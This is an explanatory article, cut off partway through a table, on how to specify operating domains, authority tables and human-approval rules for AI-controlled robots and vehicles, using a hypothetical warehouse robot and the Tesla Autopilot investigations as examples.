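# Operating principles and decision limits for AI built into physical equipment

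## What does it mean to set limits on a machine's own decisions?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device, such as a self-driving vehicle, warehouse robot, inspection drone or assistive machine in healthcare. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel at an automotive engineering congress, distinguishes it from older automation, which often follows predefined sequences in structured surroundings. An embodied AI system has to make choices based on the situation it encounters. Setting limits on such a machine means stating beforehand which of those choices it may make without a person, which rules should govern them, and what must happen when a decision is outside its authority.

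This question does not yet arise for most robots. They still run pre-programmed sequences or have a person steering them remotely, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of its newest robot models. But exceptions are reaching ordinary workplaces. In May, the warehouse robotics company Nomagic (2026) announced that the Swiss retailer Brack.Alltron was bringing learned control models into live operation at a site where robots also work nights and Sundays.

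An invented robot illustrates the problem. It has a wheeled base and one arm, and it moves bins in warehouse aisles that it shares with workers. It can carry 10 kg and has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* describes a similar real robot, which moved 60 containers an hour in a German electronics factory, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in over 90% of its picks and placements. At that pace, a 90% success rate would mean about six failures an hour, and each failure would require a decision about whether the robot should try again, leave the container or call somebody.

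### From sensor to motor

The machine makes its choices in a loop. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) breaks this loop into steps that fit the example robot well. Perception software turns camera images and scanner readings into an estimate of the surroundings, such as a bin on the second shelf and a worker walking four metres ahead. A predictive model then generates possible futures, including events the robot does not control, such as the worker turning round. The planner uses these futures to select a sequence of actions. The robot carries out only the first action, updates its estimate of the surroundings and starts again. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes this continuous feedback in its definition of the field.

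A machine's "decision" can be as large as choosing which bin to fetch first or as small as correcting its wheels by two degrees. Anyone who writes limits has to make clear which size of decision they apply to.

Controllers also differ in how they get from sensing to acting. In a programmed controller, an engineer writes the rule, such as "if the distance to a person falls below two metres, set the speed to zero". A colleague can read the rule, dispute the number and change it. In a learned controller, engineers instead fit a function, $a = \pi_\theta(o, \ell)$, where $o$ is the sensor data, $\ell$ is an instruction in words, $a$ is the motor commands and $\theta$ is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs resemble recorded demonstrations or earn a high score in simulation.

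No single number in $\theta$ encodes the two-metre rule. The robot may well stop for people because the demonstrations showed that, but nobody can point to the line that makes it stop, or be confident that it will stop for a worker crouching behind a trolley if no demonstration included one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper by the group Grid Robotics, acknowledges that learned policies can still get worse when scenes or instructions change. Li and colleagues add that single models that turn sensor data directly into actions are harder to interpret, and so need more testing after development. Because an engineer cannot limit such a controller by editing a line, the limit has to go into the training, the instructions or separate equipment around the model, and somebody has to test whether it works.

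### Two models in one robot

Many current robots split decisions between two models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this design as common among humanoids. An embodied reasoning model handles planning. It is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines its special skill as relating objects and spatial concepts to the real world in a form that robots can use. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a short instruction into motor commands.

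*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, picks suitable clothes and issues an instruction, such as to pack the rain jacket. The VLA splits this instruction into steps that take a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and moves the arms. The reasoning model then checks for success and decides when to go on. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that in the 2026 generation, a robot's developer declares a VLA or a navigation program as a tool, and the reasoning model calls it. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on a two-armed wheeled robot, where the control program queries the reasoning model once before and once after each step.

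The hypothetical warehouse robot also has this design. When a worker asks for a bin to be brought to the packing station, the reasoning model produces the steps (drive to the aisle, find the bin, lift it, drive back, set it down), and the vision-language-action (VLA) model carries out the lifting. Conventional control software beneath both models keeps the wheels at the commanded speed and the joints at the commanded angles.

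The sentence that passes between the two models is a useful place to limit decisions, because a program or a person can read "lift the bin from the top shelf" and refuse it before the robot moves. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out, however, that in Figure AI's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 the upper module passes down only a latent representation, a string of numbers without wording, so nobody can read the high-level decision at that point. Some planners also bypass the VLA and send movement targets straight to the body controller, so a rule written for sentences does not cover those commands.

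The planner's checks can also be wrong. Hansen and Xu report that in Google's own tests, the new reasoning model assigned video frames to the correct one of five bands of task progress 57.4% of the time, more often than the competing models tested. A rule like "release the bin only once it rests on the shelf" depends on estimates of this kind.

### Principles, permission and ability

The phrase "operating principles" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A maintenance technician would use it to mean how a robot works, including its cameras, planner, vision-language-action model (VLA) and motors. A safety manager would use it to mean norms, which are the stated goals, priorities and rules by which the machine's AI is meant to choose its actions. Limits on decisions are operating principles in this second sense. Suppose a manual contains the sentence "the robot slows down near people",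 and the robot once fails to do so. If the sentence is a description, it is false, but if it is a norm, the robot has broken it and somebody has to act.

People also confuse what a machine can do with what it may do. Sifakis separates capabilities (what is feasible for the machine), norms (what the rules permit, require or forbid) and values (which of the permitted options it should prefer). For example, a car can't drive through a concrete barrier, but it can drive through a red light even though the rules forbid it. He also counts authority among an agent's attributes. A police car has the authority to stop other vehicles, and this has little to do with its physical capabilities.

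A little notation helps. For a situation $s$, let $C(s)$ be the actions the machine is able to carry out, $P(s)$ those its rules permit, and $D(s)$ those it may take without a person's approval. Decision authority is $D(s)$, and in a sound specification it lies inside both of the others:

$$D(s) \subseteq C(s) \cap P(s)$$

The example robot can swing a 10 kg bin over a kneeling worker, so the action is in $C$, but a sensible rule keeps it out of $P$. Entering an aisle closed for stocktaking might be in $P$ but outside $D$, because a supervisor has to agree first.

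These sets change for different reasons. A software release can expand a machine's capability overnight. Parada writes that DeepMind's earlier models controlled a humanoid's upper body for work at a table, while Gemini Robotics 2 also makes it walk and crouch. Installing the update does not mean that a company has decided to let the robot walk around the building. Capability can also shrink. When brakes wear, for instance, a machine can become unable to comply with a rule that it stop within half a metre.

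Norms also conflict, so they need an order of priority. *Embodied AI in Action* uses the example of a double yellow line, which a human driver or an automated car may have to cross to avoid a hazard. Li and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for a transparent hierarchy of decision principles instead of strict obedience to each rule. The argument is reasonable, but permission to break a rule for safety's sake is only as reliable as the machine's judgement that safety is at stake.

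In Sifakis's view, an agent respects a norm in the full sense only if it acts intentionally, understands the rule and bears the consequences, and current AI systems do none of this. Even if one accepts that view, one can still write limits as requirements on the machine's behaviour, which the people who build and run it have to ensure that it meets.

In machine learning, "decision boundary" has a separate technical meaning: the line between the inputs a classifier puts in one category and those it puts in another. A person detector, for example, has a boundary between images of workers and images of coats on hooks. This boundary results from training, not from someone deciding what the machine is permitted to do. It still affects how those permissions work in practice, because a rule about slowing down near people takes effect only when the detector registers a person.

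### What a body changes

A reader can discard a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* notes that a robot can act on an error before a person has had the chance to examine it.

Some of that motion is irreversible, such as dropping a bin, so even routine software habits become risky. A program that gets no reply to a request will often send it again. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* warns that a robot may have carried out an action even if no reply arrives, so repeating the command can make it act twice. Cancelling is no simpler, because requesting a stop, accepting the request and coming to rest are separate events, and the arm may still be moving when the software has registered the cancellation.

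Time is also short. The table uses timings collected in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* and from *CLIFT* (2026), which describes a humanoid whose VLA executes 1.6 seconds of movement before replanning. The last column shows how far the example robot would travel in each time at top speed.

| What is being computed | Time per decision or update | Distance covered at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Body control (balance, joint angles, wheel speed) | 1–20 ms | 1.5 mm to 3 cm |
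| Learned motion skills, including VLAs | 5–200 ms | under 1 cm to 30 cm |
| One committed stretch of movement in *CLIFT* | 1.6 s | 2.4 m |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's flagship model) steering through a simulated city | 7.7 s | about 11.6 m |
| GPT-6 Astra issuing robot actions directly | 18.56 s | about 27.8 m |

The two Astra figures come from different tasks, and planners built for robots are faster. *UniFS* (2026) gives one to five decisions a second as typical for the slow half of a two-speed design. It also describes the weakness of such designs: the fast half may be acting on a plan made for a scene that has since changed. In the simulated city, traffic kept moving while the models computed, and models with longer delays collided more often. Few people can read a request, look up and answer within 1.6 seconds, so somebody has to set the limits on quick decisions in advance rather than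 rely on a human supervisor.

The people at risk often did not choose the machine. Unlike someone who opens a chatbot to ask a question, a worker in the aisle, a visiting electrician or a pedestrian at a crossing has agreed to nothing and may not know that a robot is there. An opinion article in Fair Observer argues that control over physical AI includes protecting people from being forced to accept unsafe automation, and that workers need to be able to report dangerous behaviour without retaliation. The robot therefore cannot take its limits only from whoever gives it instructions, because the worker who wants the bin quickly is not the one kneeling in its path.

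### Who sets the limits, and what they have to write

Several organisations can be involved in producing and using one machine. The developer makes the AI or the machine, the integrator fits it into a workplace or product, and the deployer puts it to use. For the warehouse robot, the firm that trained the models and the firm that built the chassis are both developers. The engineering company that mounts the scanners and connects the robot to the stock system is the integrator, and the warehouse operator is the deployer. One company may hold all three roles.

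The model developer, the integrator and the deployer each know things the others don't, so none of them can set the limits alone. Google offers its reasoning model to developers generally, so it cannot know every robot the model will control. The integrator knows the sensors and the payload, and Stanford Law School notes that the same model output can have different consequences depending on sensor placement, delay and load. Only the deployer knows how people behave on site, such as whether the night shift takes a short cut through a particular aisle. Stanford Law School therefore recommends assigning duties before deployment, with one clear point of responsibility for the system in operation, and does not accept a complicated supply chain as an excuse for the deployer. Laws and standards determine part of this division of duties.

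What these parties have to produce between them is a specification. A complete one has six parts:

- **Permitted conditions.** The places, surroundings and tasks for which the machine may run by itself, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). For the warehouse robot this covers matters like floor, lighting and how many people are about.
- **Authority table.** A list of decision types that gives for each whether the machine acts alone, acts and reports, asks first or never acts.
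- **Principles and their order.** The goals and rules for choosing among permitted actions, and which of them gives way when two conflict, say prompt delivery and keeping clear of people.
- **Enforced limits.** A safety envelope of hard bounds on speed, force, distance or position. A component separate from the AI model enforces them, so that they hold even when the model is wrong.
- **Fallback.** What the machine does when it fails or leaves its permitted conditions, and the stable state it should reach, known as the minimal risk condition. Stopping is the usual choice, though a robot that stops across a fire exit has created a new hazard.
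- **Evidence.** The tests, records and reasoning that support the claim that the machine keeps to the rest. Arranged as a structured argument for a stated use, they form a safety case.

The parts depend on one another. A speed limit that suits a long, empty aisle may be too high once the permitted conditions include blind corners, and an authority table that refers many questions to a supervisor works only if a supervisor is on shift. None of this exists yet for the invented robot. Its data sheet lists its capabilities, 1.5 metres per second and 10 kg, but these don't determine whether it may pass a worker at full speed with a loaded bin.

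## Where and for which tasks may the machine run by itself?

Car engineers have the most practice at writing down where a machine may run by itself. They call the result an operational design domain (ODD), a term from SAE J3016, the classification of driving automation by the engineering society SAE International. J3016 sorts systems into levels from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving they do. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver constantly watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself but can require the driver to take over, and at Level 4 it can drive without one. The level does not specify where the system can operate, so a shuttle that circles a campus at 20 km/h and a taxi that crosses a city at night can both be Level 4.

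The operational design domain (ODD) specifies the places, weather, times of day and traffic in which a car may drive itself. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that only Level 5 needs no ODD, because a Level 5 car would by definition have no such limits.

### From "good weather" to a number

Standards bodies have drawn up hierarchical checklists of operating conditions to help engineers avoid overlooking any. The main one for road vehicles is ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023), which was written for automated driving. Its scenery branch covers fixed things, such as zones, lanes, signs, road edges and road surface. The environment branch covers weather, light, airborne particles and radio connection, and a third branch covers moving objects such as other vehicles and pedestrians. *Toward an Agricultural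 Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies the idea to farm machines and describes the same three groups in OpenODD, a related format from the automotive standards body ASAM.

Each branch divides until it reaches something measurable. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), for example, one path runs from environment to weather to rain, and every attribute at the end of a path has a unit and a constraint. "Good weather" has no unit or constraint, so people can disagree about it and a program cannot evaluate it. The part of the ISO tree that *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces measures rain in millimetres per hour, with one band running from 2.5 to 7.6, so a limit such as "rain below 2.5 mm/h" can be checked with a rain gauge.

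The writer also has to decide how to treat everything the list leaves out. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the measured conditions. An inclusive list gives a permitted range $A_i$ for each, and the machine may run only if every condition is in its range:

$$x_1 \in A_1 \ \text{and} \ \dots \ \text{and} \ x_n \in A_n$$

An exclusive list instead gives forbidden ranges $B_i$, and the machine may run as long as no $x_i$ lies in its $B_i$. The two kinds of list differ when the machine meets something nobody anticipated. Suppose builders hang plastic sheeting across a warehouse aisle. If an inclusive list permits only racking, bins, pallets and people, the sheeting is outside the domain and the robot has to stay away. An exclusive list that doesn't include sheeting lets the robot drive on. Inclusive lists are therefore safer, but they cause more needless stops. Engineers often write an inclusive list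 with exceptions, such as "aisles 1 to 20, except aisle 7".

ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD, the conditions in which the machine can work, from the target operational domain, the conditions in which someone wants to use it. A deployer should compare the two before buying. If the lights are dimmed to 80 lux for the night shift and the robot needs 100, the deployer can change the lighting or keep the robot off that shift, but rewording the manual will not make the robot able to work in dimmer light.

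### Conditions the machine cannot sense

A threshold is useful only if something measures the quantity. Take two situations, $s_1$ inside the domain and $s_2$ outside it, that happen to produce identical sensor readings, $o(s_1) = o(s_2)$. Any program $m$ that works from those readings must then give the same answer in both:

$$m(o(s_1)) = m(o(s_2))$$

A machine cannot enforce a limit on itself if the limit depends on a condition it cannot sense. When its sensors give the same readings in safe and unsafe situations, the software will either let the machine run when it should not or stop it unnecessarily. Better software cannot fix this, because the readings don't contain the information needed to tell the situations apart.

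Conditions that impair a sensor are especially difficult to handle because the same sensor has to detect them, as when glare blinds a camera. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. Tesla equipped its cars with software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes covered by NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the software might have affected three of the nine.

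Tesla claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the glare problem, and NHTSA cited the call when it closed the first stage of its investigation. But the agency did not know which cars had the updated detection software, and in March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In July it sent Tesla 24 requests for information. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the US outlet Electrek, the requests cover, among other subjects, a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. Nine crashes among so many cars do not establish a crash rate, and NHTSA suspects under-reporting, but they show that a car can have a detector for a condition and still fail to detect that condition.

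A designer can address such a condition by adding a sensor that fails in different circumstances, such as a laser scanner that still measures distance in the dark. Otherwise a person has to watch for the condition, and the specification should list it as a rule for the site instead of a limit on the machine.

### The example robot's domain

The table applies all this to the warehouse robot. The robot and the numbers are hypothetical, and an integrator would have to derive real ones from tests.

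| Condition | Permitted | Sensor or check |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Aisles 1–20 except 7 | Laser scanner matched to a stored map |
| Floor grip | Wheel slip below 5% | Wheel counters compared with a motion sensor |
| Light | At least 120 lux | Light meter beside the camera |
| Camera view | Test marks on the robot's arm are legible | Camera, every 10 seconds |
| Connection | Stock system replies within 1 second | Timer |
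| People | At most 3 within 8 metres | Laser scanner and camera |
| Forklifts | None in the same aisle | Receiver for radio tags on the forklifts |
| Load | At most 10 kg, including the bin | Force sensor in the wrist |
| Bin contents | No glass, chemicals or batteries | Barcode, looked up in the stock record |

The cameras in this example need only 100 lux. The threshold is 120 lux because the light meter may read up to 20% too high, so a reading of 120 guarantees a true value of at least 100. A lamp that flickers around the threshold would make the robot start and stop repeatedly. The integrator can prevent this by requiring a higher reading, such as 140 lux, before the robot resumes.

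Some of the checks have gaps. The test marks on the arm reveal a dirty lens but not haze at the far end of the aisle. The robot detects a wet floor only by slipping on it, perhaps with 10 kg in its gripper, so the site needs a rule that cleaners close an aisle in the stock system before they mop it. The forklift check misses a hired forklift without a tag, although the scanner should still register it as an obstacle. The check on contents relies on someone having packed the bin and entered the record correctly.

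The ranges also allow every condition to be at its worst at once, with three people nearby, a full load and barely enough light, so testers have to try the conditions in combination.

### Intended use, indications and envelopes

Other fields set similar limits but define them differently. For factory machinery, the basic safety standard, ISO 12100, starts from the intended use, as described in the manufacturer's instructions. The designer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. Workers might climb onto the example robot for a ride or hang a coat over its scanner. An ODD describes the conditions for which a system was built, and it can be complete without covering either behaviour.

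Medical device makers in the United States state indications for use, which specify the disease or condition a device is for and which patients it is for. An assistive robot might be indicated for adults who can press a stop button, which is a limit on the person rather than the room. Doctors may use a device outside its indications on their own judgement, so the indications restrict what the maker can claim more than what the user can do.

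For ships, Rødseth and colleagues have proposed an "operational envelope", which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* lists as a concept related to the ODD. The envelope also covers how people and automation share the work. This matters on a vessel where the automation may steer in open water while an operator on shore takes charge near a harbour. It also matters in a warehouse that has one supervisor during the day and none at night.

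Foreseeable misuse is the most important of these additions to include in a robot's ODD. It was the central issue in the largest public investigation of a driver-assistance system.

### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance system, distinct from FSD. It combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. Tesla stated in its recall filing, which accompanies a copy of NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), that Autosteer is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", which have ramps and no crossings. The filing adds that Autosteer does not engage when its conditions are not met, and that it may warn the driver or restrict speed when surroundings limit its function.

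NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021. The reason, as NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) records, was a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. Investigators went on to review 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. For the earlier 446 they used video, data recorders and logs in depth, while for the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, with video and logs for some. They also drove the cars and compared Autopilot with other makers' systems. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary, sorts the crashes as follows, with the fatal crashes taken from the longer analysis:

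| Finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car left the road where grip was low, for example in the wet | 145 | none listed |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 | none listed |
| Set aside (too little data, other driver at fault, Autopilot not in use, unrelated) | 489 | 16 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of those, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls" with a high degree of control over the car, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

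Most of this evidence concerns inattentive drivers, so the case is an imperfect test of an unenforced domain. The crash tables do not separate crashes by road type, so they cannot show how many of the 211 frontal crashes happened where Autosteer was not meant to run. Some evidence does concern the domain directly. NHTSA describes using Autopilot on low-grip roads as outside Tesla's recommendations. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y at highway speed struck a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. The highway had cross traffic, so it was not a controlled-access road. Road type is also much easier to check than glare, since a car with satellite navigation and a map can look it up.

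Tesla says the driver is the operator and must stay attentive with hands on the wheel, which makes the driver responsible for keeping the system within its operating domain. That is a fair account of Level 2, but 59 hazards were in plain view for five seconds or more, which is strong evidence that drivers did not do this reliably. The investigation cannot establish whether Autopilot made crashes more frequent overall, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve airbags.

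In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold with Autopilot in the United States, and updated their software remotely. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The update made alerts more prominent and could suspend Autosteer for repeatedly inattentive drivers. According to the text quoted by Teslarati, it also added checks for drivers using Autosteer outside controlled-access highways. The update thus let drivers keep using the feature on other roads but monitored them more closely.

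NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no change in when the warnings began after the update, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had the remedy by January 2026, but this figure measures only delivery of the update, not its effect. A Digital Trends timeline that runs into October 2026 shows no end to the second inquiry.

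Crashes have continued, though the public record often leaves the cause unclear. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), again relaying Electrek, describes three fatal crashes between October 2025 and May 2026 for which Tesla's reports listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla withheld the software version and whether the road was inside the approved operating area, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars were operating within their stated limits. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a marked freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that the system was active.

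### Robots without a fixed task

J3016 deals with a single task, driving, but a robot that accepts instructions in ordinary language has no fixed task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card (the short document that a developer publishes with a model), describes a VLA meant as a general base for many tasks on two-armed robots. The card lists as a known limitation that the model has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training. Restricting the ODD to "only tasks similar to the training data" would add another condition that the machine cannot readily sense. For example, "fold the towel" and "fold the tablecloth" look equally ordinary, even if the training covered only one of them.

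Performance also depends on the robot's body. With the most training data tried, the model succeeded 53.3% and 75.6% of the time on two robots that were introduced only in the last stage of training. An ODD for a learned controller therefore has to specify the hardware as well as the surroundings.

The strictest way to handle an open-ended task is a whitelist, a list of permitted jobs. For the example robot, it could consist of three verbs (fetch, carry, set down), four registered types of bin and the 19 permitted aisles. That makes 228 combinations, few enough for a test team to work through. A small program would compare each of the planner's instructions with the list before the VLA received it. This check works only if the planner's instructions are readable sentences, and the list must be detailed enough that "set down in aisle 4" does not include the floor in front of the fire door.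 A whitelist also gives up much of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose robot worth buying. The deployer can recover some of it by adding jobs one at a time, with tests for each.

Staged release restricts who uses a machine while its makers find out what it can safely do. Google DeepMind distributes On-Device 2 only to a selected group of "trusted testers", whereas its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is open to developers through a programming interface. A deployer can do the same inside one building, starting in a single aisle with no people in it and widening the domain as results come in. Each step needs a criterion, such as a number of hours without a dropped bin, or people will widen the domain when they become impatient. The On-Device 2 card gives no criterion for admitting more users.

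Developers also publish exclusions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for its reasoning model, tells users not to apply the model to safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. The On-Device 2 card does not cover the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control, because Google DeepMind evaluated that model mainly on standing robots doing two-armed work.

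Integrators can use these exclusions to see which uses the developer has not vouched for, but the wording is broad. Almost any robot strong enough to be useful could damage property if it malfunctioned, so a literal reading of the ER 2 card rules out most paid work. The model also has no dependable way to enforce the exclusions, much as Autosteer's highway limit was only written in a document. The two cards are also hard to reconcile. The On-Device 2 card recommends pairing a VLA with an embodied reasoning model for "high-level semantic safety", alongside conventional controllers and hardware protection, while Google DeepMind bars its own embodied reasoning model from safety-critical applications.

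The example robot conflicts with both cards. It has wheels and one arm, so On-Device 2's evaluation does not cover it. It also carries 10 kg past people, so a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. To build it on these models, an integrator would have to get Google's agreement to the use, run its own tests on the moving robot, and protect the workers in a way that does not depend on either model.

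## Which decisions need a person?

A robot can be operating within its permitted conditions and still face a decision that its deployer would not want it to make alone, such as whether to enter aisle 12 while the aisle is closed for stocktaking. Engineers have long used scales that run from full human control to full automation to describe how people and machines divide work.

### What the scales measure

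The oldest scale in wide use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels, and at level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs them only if they ask, and at level 9 only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it acts without involving anyone.

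The scale describes who chooses an action and how much the person learns about it. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the robot does when the person doesn't respond. If the supervisor is at lunch, a level 5 robot waits outside the closed aisle, while a level 6 robot drives in.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four, each running from manual to automatic, for gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. At the closed aisle, the robot's scanner and software automatically gather and analyse the information. The supervisor selects the action and the robot carries it out. Three functions are highly automated and one is not, so an average of the four levels would misdescribe every function.

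The SAE levels specify how much of the driving a system does and who must respond when it reaches a limit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft in the EU, uses a scale based more closely on who has the authority to decide. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Level 1 AI assists a person who keeps full authority, and Level 2 AI works with the person as a team. At Level 3 the AI decides and acts, either with a person who can override it (3A) or without one (3B).

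All four schemes are useful in practice because a buyer or regulator can learn something from a single label. They are weaker as predictions of how people will perform. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue in which the engineer David Kaber questioned the assumptions behind these schemes. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed in a reply to Kaber that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

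### One label for a whole machine

A single level also doesn't show who makes which decisions. An opinion article in Observer claims that the robot dogs now patrolling American data centers "do not make a single decision on their own", and that the same boundary holds wherever police and security robots work. Yet one of its examples is a Dubai police robot that moves through crowds independently. That robot constantly decides how close to pass to people, while its operators decide how to respond to a suspected threat. "Robots observe, humans decide" is a reasonable policy for the use of force, but it doesn't cover the robot's decisions about movement, which could lead it to knock somebody over.

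Equipment can be highly automated in one decision and under close human control in another. The example robot could stop automatically for anyone in its path and still wait for permission at every closed aisle. A single scale can also obscure this by making it seem that more automation always means less human control.

The remedy is an authority table, which specifies for each type of decision whether the machine acts alone, acts and reports, asks first or never acts. "Acts and reports" corresponds to level 7 of the old scale and "asks first" to level 5. The table deliberately omits level 6, because nobody should be able to approve a movement by failing to notice a message. The table is the written form of the machine's decision authority, $D(s)$.

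The table also has a weakness, because software must identify the type of decision before it can apply the right row. For example, it has to recognise that "drive to bay 3" means entering a closed aisle. A table therefore works best on the planner's readable instructions, where a small program can look up the aisle in the stock system. It cannot govern each small correction the VLA makes while lifting a bin, so those corrections need a safety envelope instead.

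### Criteria for placing a decision

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published detailed guidance on where to require human approval for agentic AI, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions over several steps. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and atypical behaviour. It also suggests letting users add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount. The government launched the framework in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and version 1.5 followed in May.

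Version 1.5 adds an example from Dayos, a company that automates office software. Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault but needs an engineer's approval before it changes anything. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

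The framework has no section on robots, though it mentions "controlling devices" as an example of what an agent's tools can do. Shariff (2026) claims in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that Singapore has explicitly extended the framework to agents that control devices, with approval gates for "exactly this class of system", but the text does not go that far. Singapore is handling robots separately. Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* sets out an agenda for future standards, and SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore to test physical AI in Punggol Digital District* describes a planned public testbed where robots must stay within defined operational parameters. The approval criteria can still be applied to robots if the writer adds the time available as a criterion and treats the machine's confidence with care.

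Five properties of a decision then determine its row:

- **Severity.** How much harm could a wrong choice do, and to whom? Dropping a box of towels costs little, while dropping it on a worker may not.
- **Reversibility.** The robot can drive back out of the wrong aisle. It cannot undo a crushed parcel.
- **Time available.** If the harm would arrive before a person could answer, asking is not an option.
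- **Unusualness.** IMDA's example is a delivery route twice as long as the median. The warehouse robot could apply the same test to its own trips.
- **Confidence.** A low estimate of success is a reason to ask.

Some of these can be combined in a rough calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the machine's proposal is wrong, $H$ the loss if a wrong proposal goes ahead, $m$ the probability that the reviewer misses the error, and $k$ the cost of asking. Leaving aside good proposals that the reviewer wrongly refuses, acting alone costs $pH$ on average and asking costs $pmH + k$. Asking is worthwhile when

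$$p(1-m)H > k$$

Suppose a robot proposes to pull a bin from a leaning stack. It is wrong 2% of the time, a collapse ruins €500 of goods, and asking a supervisor costs €2 in lost time. If the supervisor misses 40% of the errors, asking saves an average of €6 per proposal, which is more than it costs. If the supervisor misses 90%, asking saves only €1, so the checkpoint loses money while appearing to provide safety. This calculation works for damaged goods, but most deployers will not want to set a price on $H$ where a person could be hurt. In those cases, the severity of the harm is reason enough that a person should decide, unless waiting would be more dangerous.

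$p$ is the hardest value to obtain. A model's confidence rating is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 90% of the choices it rates at 90% turn out to be right. The integrator can check this against logged decisions, but the log is little help for situations the robot has never encountered. The robot therefore needs a separate test for unusual situations, and high confidence should never move a decision from "asks first" to "acts alone", though low confidence can safely do the reverse.

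### The example robot's table

The entries below are again hypothetical.

| Decision | Authority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop for a person | Acts alone | No time to ask |
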